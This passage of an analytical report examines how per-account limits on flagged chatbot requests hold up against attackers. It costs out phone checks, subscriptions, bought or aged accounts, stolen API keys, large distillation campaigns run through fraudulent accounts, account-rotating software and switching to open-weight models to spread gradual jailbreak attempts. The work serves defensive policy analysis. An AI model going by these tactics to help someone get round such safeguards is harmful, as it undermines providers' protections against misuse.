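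OpenAI takes advantage of this when it checks phones. According to OpenAI's *Can I use a premium number, landline, Google Voice, or other VoIP*, it rejects landlines, internet phone numbers and premium numbers because it associates them with fraud. This pushes attackers towards real SIM cards, but also shuts out honest users who have only an internet number. However, OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* states that the company no longer requires a phone check to open an account or use ChatGPT, only to create a first API key. The prices in the table may therefore not apply to ChatGPT accounts, and an attacker could need little more than another email address and a few minutes to open a new one.

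Moreno, Matic and colleagues (2023), in *Your Code is 0000*, studied free services that let anyone receive text messages on shared phone numbers. They note that people also use these numbers to protect their privacy when they open accounts, so a platform that blocks the numbers will turn away some users with no bad intentions.

### Payment, identity and account age

Requiring payment raises the price of an account much further. CostBench's *Verify* (2026) recorded ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month in June 2026. If every account needed such a subscription, five would cost $100 a month and 25,000 would cost $500,000. Part of this replaces what the attacker would otherwise spend on queries, because a subscription includes some use of the model. Payment details can also reveal that several accounts are linked, which a phone number bought for a single use does not. But a service that accepts only paying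 customers excludes people without a suitable card and many who can't afford the fee.

People shut out this way may turn to resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) attributes the market in unofficial access to leading models partly to regional restrictions and partly to prices that can be too high for individual researchers and students. When a reseller puts many customers through the same accounts, the provider adds their flags together, as it would for a shop that sends no identifiers. If the provider closes an account, the honest customers behind it lose access until the reseller supplies another. Checks that exclude legitimate users therefore help fund services that attackers can also use.

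Identity documents are harder to get in quantity than phone numbers. An attacker who needs five verified identities has to use other people's documents or forge some, which takes more effort and carries more legal risk. However, NYU Stern's *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* points out that checks based on government documents or biometrics give the platform a lot of sensitive personal information. They also exclude anyone without an accepted document, and probably deter some people who have one but don't want to link it to their questions about an illness.

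A service can also trust older accounts more. If it keeps accounts under strict limits for their first 30 days, an attacker has to open them a month in advance. Thousands of accounts can age at the same time, so the attacker only has to wait once, and honest new users face the strict limits for just as long. An attacker can also avoid the wait by buying an account that someone else opened. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) examined 38,253 accounts advertised on public marketplaces, where one seller's pitch was that buyers avoid months of building up an account.

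Prices for established accounts are much less certain than those for phone checks. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) found 25,404 social media accounts on a single marketplace, with asking prices totalling $366.7 million, or about $14,400 each. Some of these prices were far above what anyone was likely to pay. The 1,590 sales with a disclosed amount came to $1.16 million, an average of about $730. At that price, the five accounts for a short attack would cost $3,650. But buyers of social media accounts mainly pay for followers, which chatbot accounts don't have, so an established chatbot account would probably cost much less.

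Attackers who steal an API key, the code that gives software access to a model, don't have to pay for a new account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who stole API keys from companies they broke into and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The provider records flags raised by a stolen key against the victim, who may have spent years building a good record. Blocking that customer stops the attack but also locks out a legitimate user.

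### Thousands of accounts at once

The best public evidence of how many accounts a well-funded group can run comes from attempts to copy a model's abilities. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic and other providers forbid competitors from doing it without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of distilling its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

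| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | over 13 million |

The three figures total more than 16 million exchanges, as Anthropic reports, or roughly 700 per account. The typical user in the earlier example would send that many requests in less than three weeks, so most accounts need not have stood out by volume. The laboratories got access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers, and replaced accounts that Anthropic banned.

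Anthropic later told US senators that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). By September, Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports, the company attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The two counts both cover May and June, so they can't be added together. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, an average of up to about 860 each. A typical user sends less than a twentieth of that, so a general rate limit could have slowed these accounts.

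All these numbers come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models and uses the episode to argue for export controls. US agencies made a similar accusation independently of Anthropic's announcements. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that in September 2026 the agencies named six companies, including Alibaba and the three laboratories, and accused them of misusing accounts and proxies.

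The laboratories wanted millions of ordinary answers for distillation, on subjects such as coding and data analysis, and were not attempting jailbreaks. Few of their requests would have counted towards a limit on restricted topics. The campaigns show only that a funded group can obtain and replace accounts on this scale. A group with 20,000 accounts, each raising four flags a week, could raise 100,000 flags in under two weeks if the service closed none of the accounts.

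But large numbers of accounts also leave traces. Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts by their shared payment methods, coordinated timing and identical patterns of use. The earlier proof about unlinkable identities does not rule out such links. If linking accounts let a service close each one after an average of one flag, the large search in the earlier example would need 100,000 accounts instead of 25,000.

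Anthropic responded partly by tightening checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most often. This also means more checks for the students, researchers and small companies to whom Anthropic had given easier access.

### Avoiding the need for new accounts

If the allowance refills at four flags a week, an attacker can save money by reusing accounts over a longer period. The search with 100,000 flags could then use 1,000 accounts for 25 weeks, and the accounts would cost $300 at the assumed price instead of $7,500.

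Attackers can also spread their queries across several providers. Since each provider keeps its own count, someone with one account at each of five companies can raise 20 flags without buying an identity or waiting. This works only if all the models can do the task and the attacker can combine their answers. Providers could partly prevent this by sharing information about attackers. Anthropic shares technical indicators of distillation with other laboratories, but a shared list of people who asked about poisons would intrude far more on privacy.

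An attacker can also switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its developer can't count requests or close accounts. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found evidence that some offenders have made this switch. In three underground forums, the researchers identified 32 listings that involved models with their safeguards removed. Most advertised finished applications, and in others, users explained how to build their own. The listings are evidence of interest in these models, but don't establish how well they worked.

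A limit cannot make an attack cost more than the cheapest alternative that works equally well, so the protection it adds depends on how far open models trail the rate-limited model on the particular task. In the tests described earlier, one open model answered hazardous biology questions as well alone as with GPT-5's help, while a weaker one could solve the security exercises only with help from GPT-5.2. A stronger open model might have needed less help, and these comparisons go out of date as new models appear.

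### Casual users, patient individuals and funded groups

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) defines attackers partly by their query budget, the number of requests they can send. This budget depends on their money, the provider's limits and their ability to get round those limits. The same factors distinguish three kinds of people who might try a gradual jailbreak.

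A casual user tries a few wordings out of curiosity or anger, usually on an account they also use for other things. A temporary block may be enough to stop them, even though a new account would cost almost nothing, because they don't want the answer badly enough to open one. Losing an account with years of saved conversations may deter them more than the price of a replacement.

Suppose a patient individual with some technical skill and perhaps a few hundred dollars needs sixty answers and raises about 450 flags getting them, as in the earlier calculation based on measured query counts. If the fifth flag permanently blocks an account, they need 113 accounts. These cost about $29 at the average US price for a phone check, or $2,260 if each requires a $20 subscription. Payment checks could therefore stop this person, but phone checks would barely slow them down. If each account's allowance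 of flags instead resets every week, ten accounts are enough to finish in under three months, with subscriptions costing about $600 in total.

Software also reduces the work of using several accounts. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that turn free access to chatbots into an interface for other programs. It traced 1,588 routes to a model, of which 19.1% could select or rotate accounts. The projects are meant to obtain free use, not forbidden answers, but the same function would spread flags across accounts. Terms of service do little to prevent this by themselves, although 35 of the 62 services whose terms Hou and colleagues could examine restrict multiple accounts or repeated claims to free allowances.

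A funded group can pay for thousands of accounts and for people to set up replacements. A company or state that expects a valuable result may accept even the $500,000 price of 25,000 subscriptions. Such a group can also hire specialists or run its own models, so a limit on one service may not be its main obstacle. A limit can still help investigators by forcing the group to use more accounts, which may share a payment method, network address or working schedule. A group that needs only 20 flags can avoid most of that exposure, because five accounts are much easier to keep apart than 25,000.
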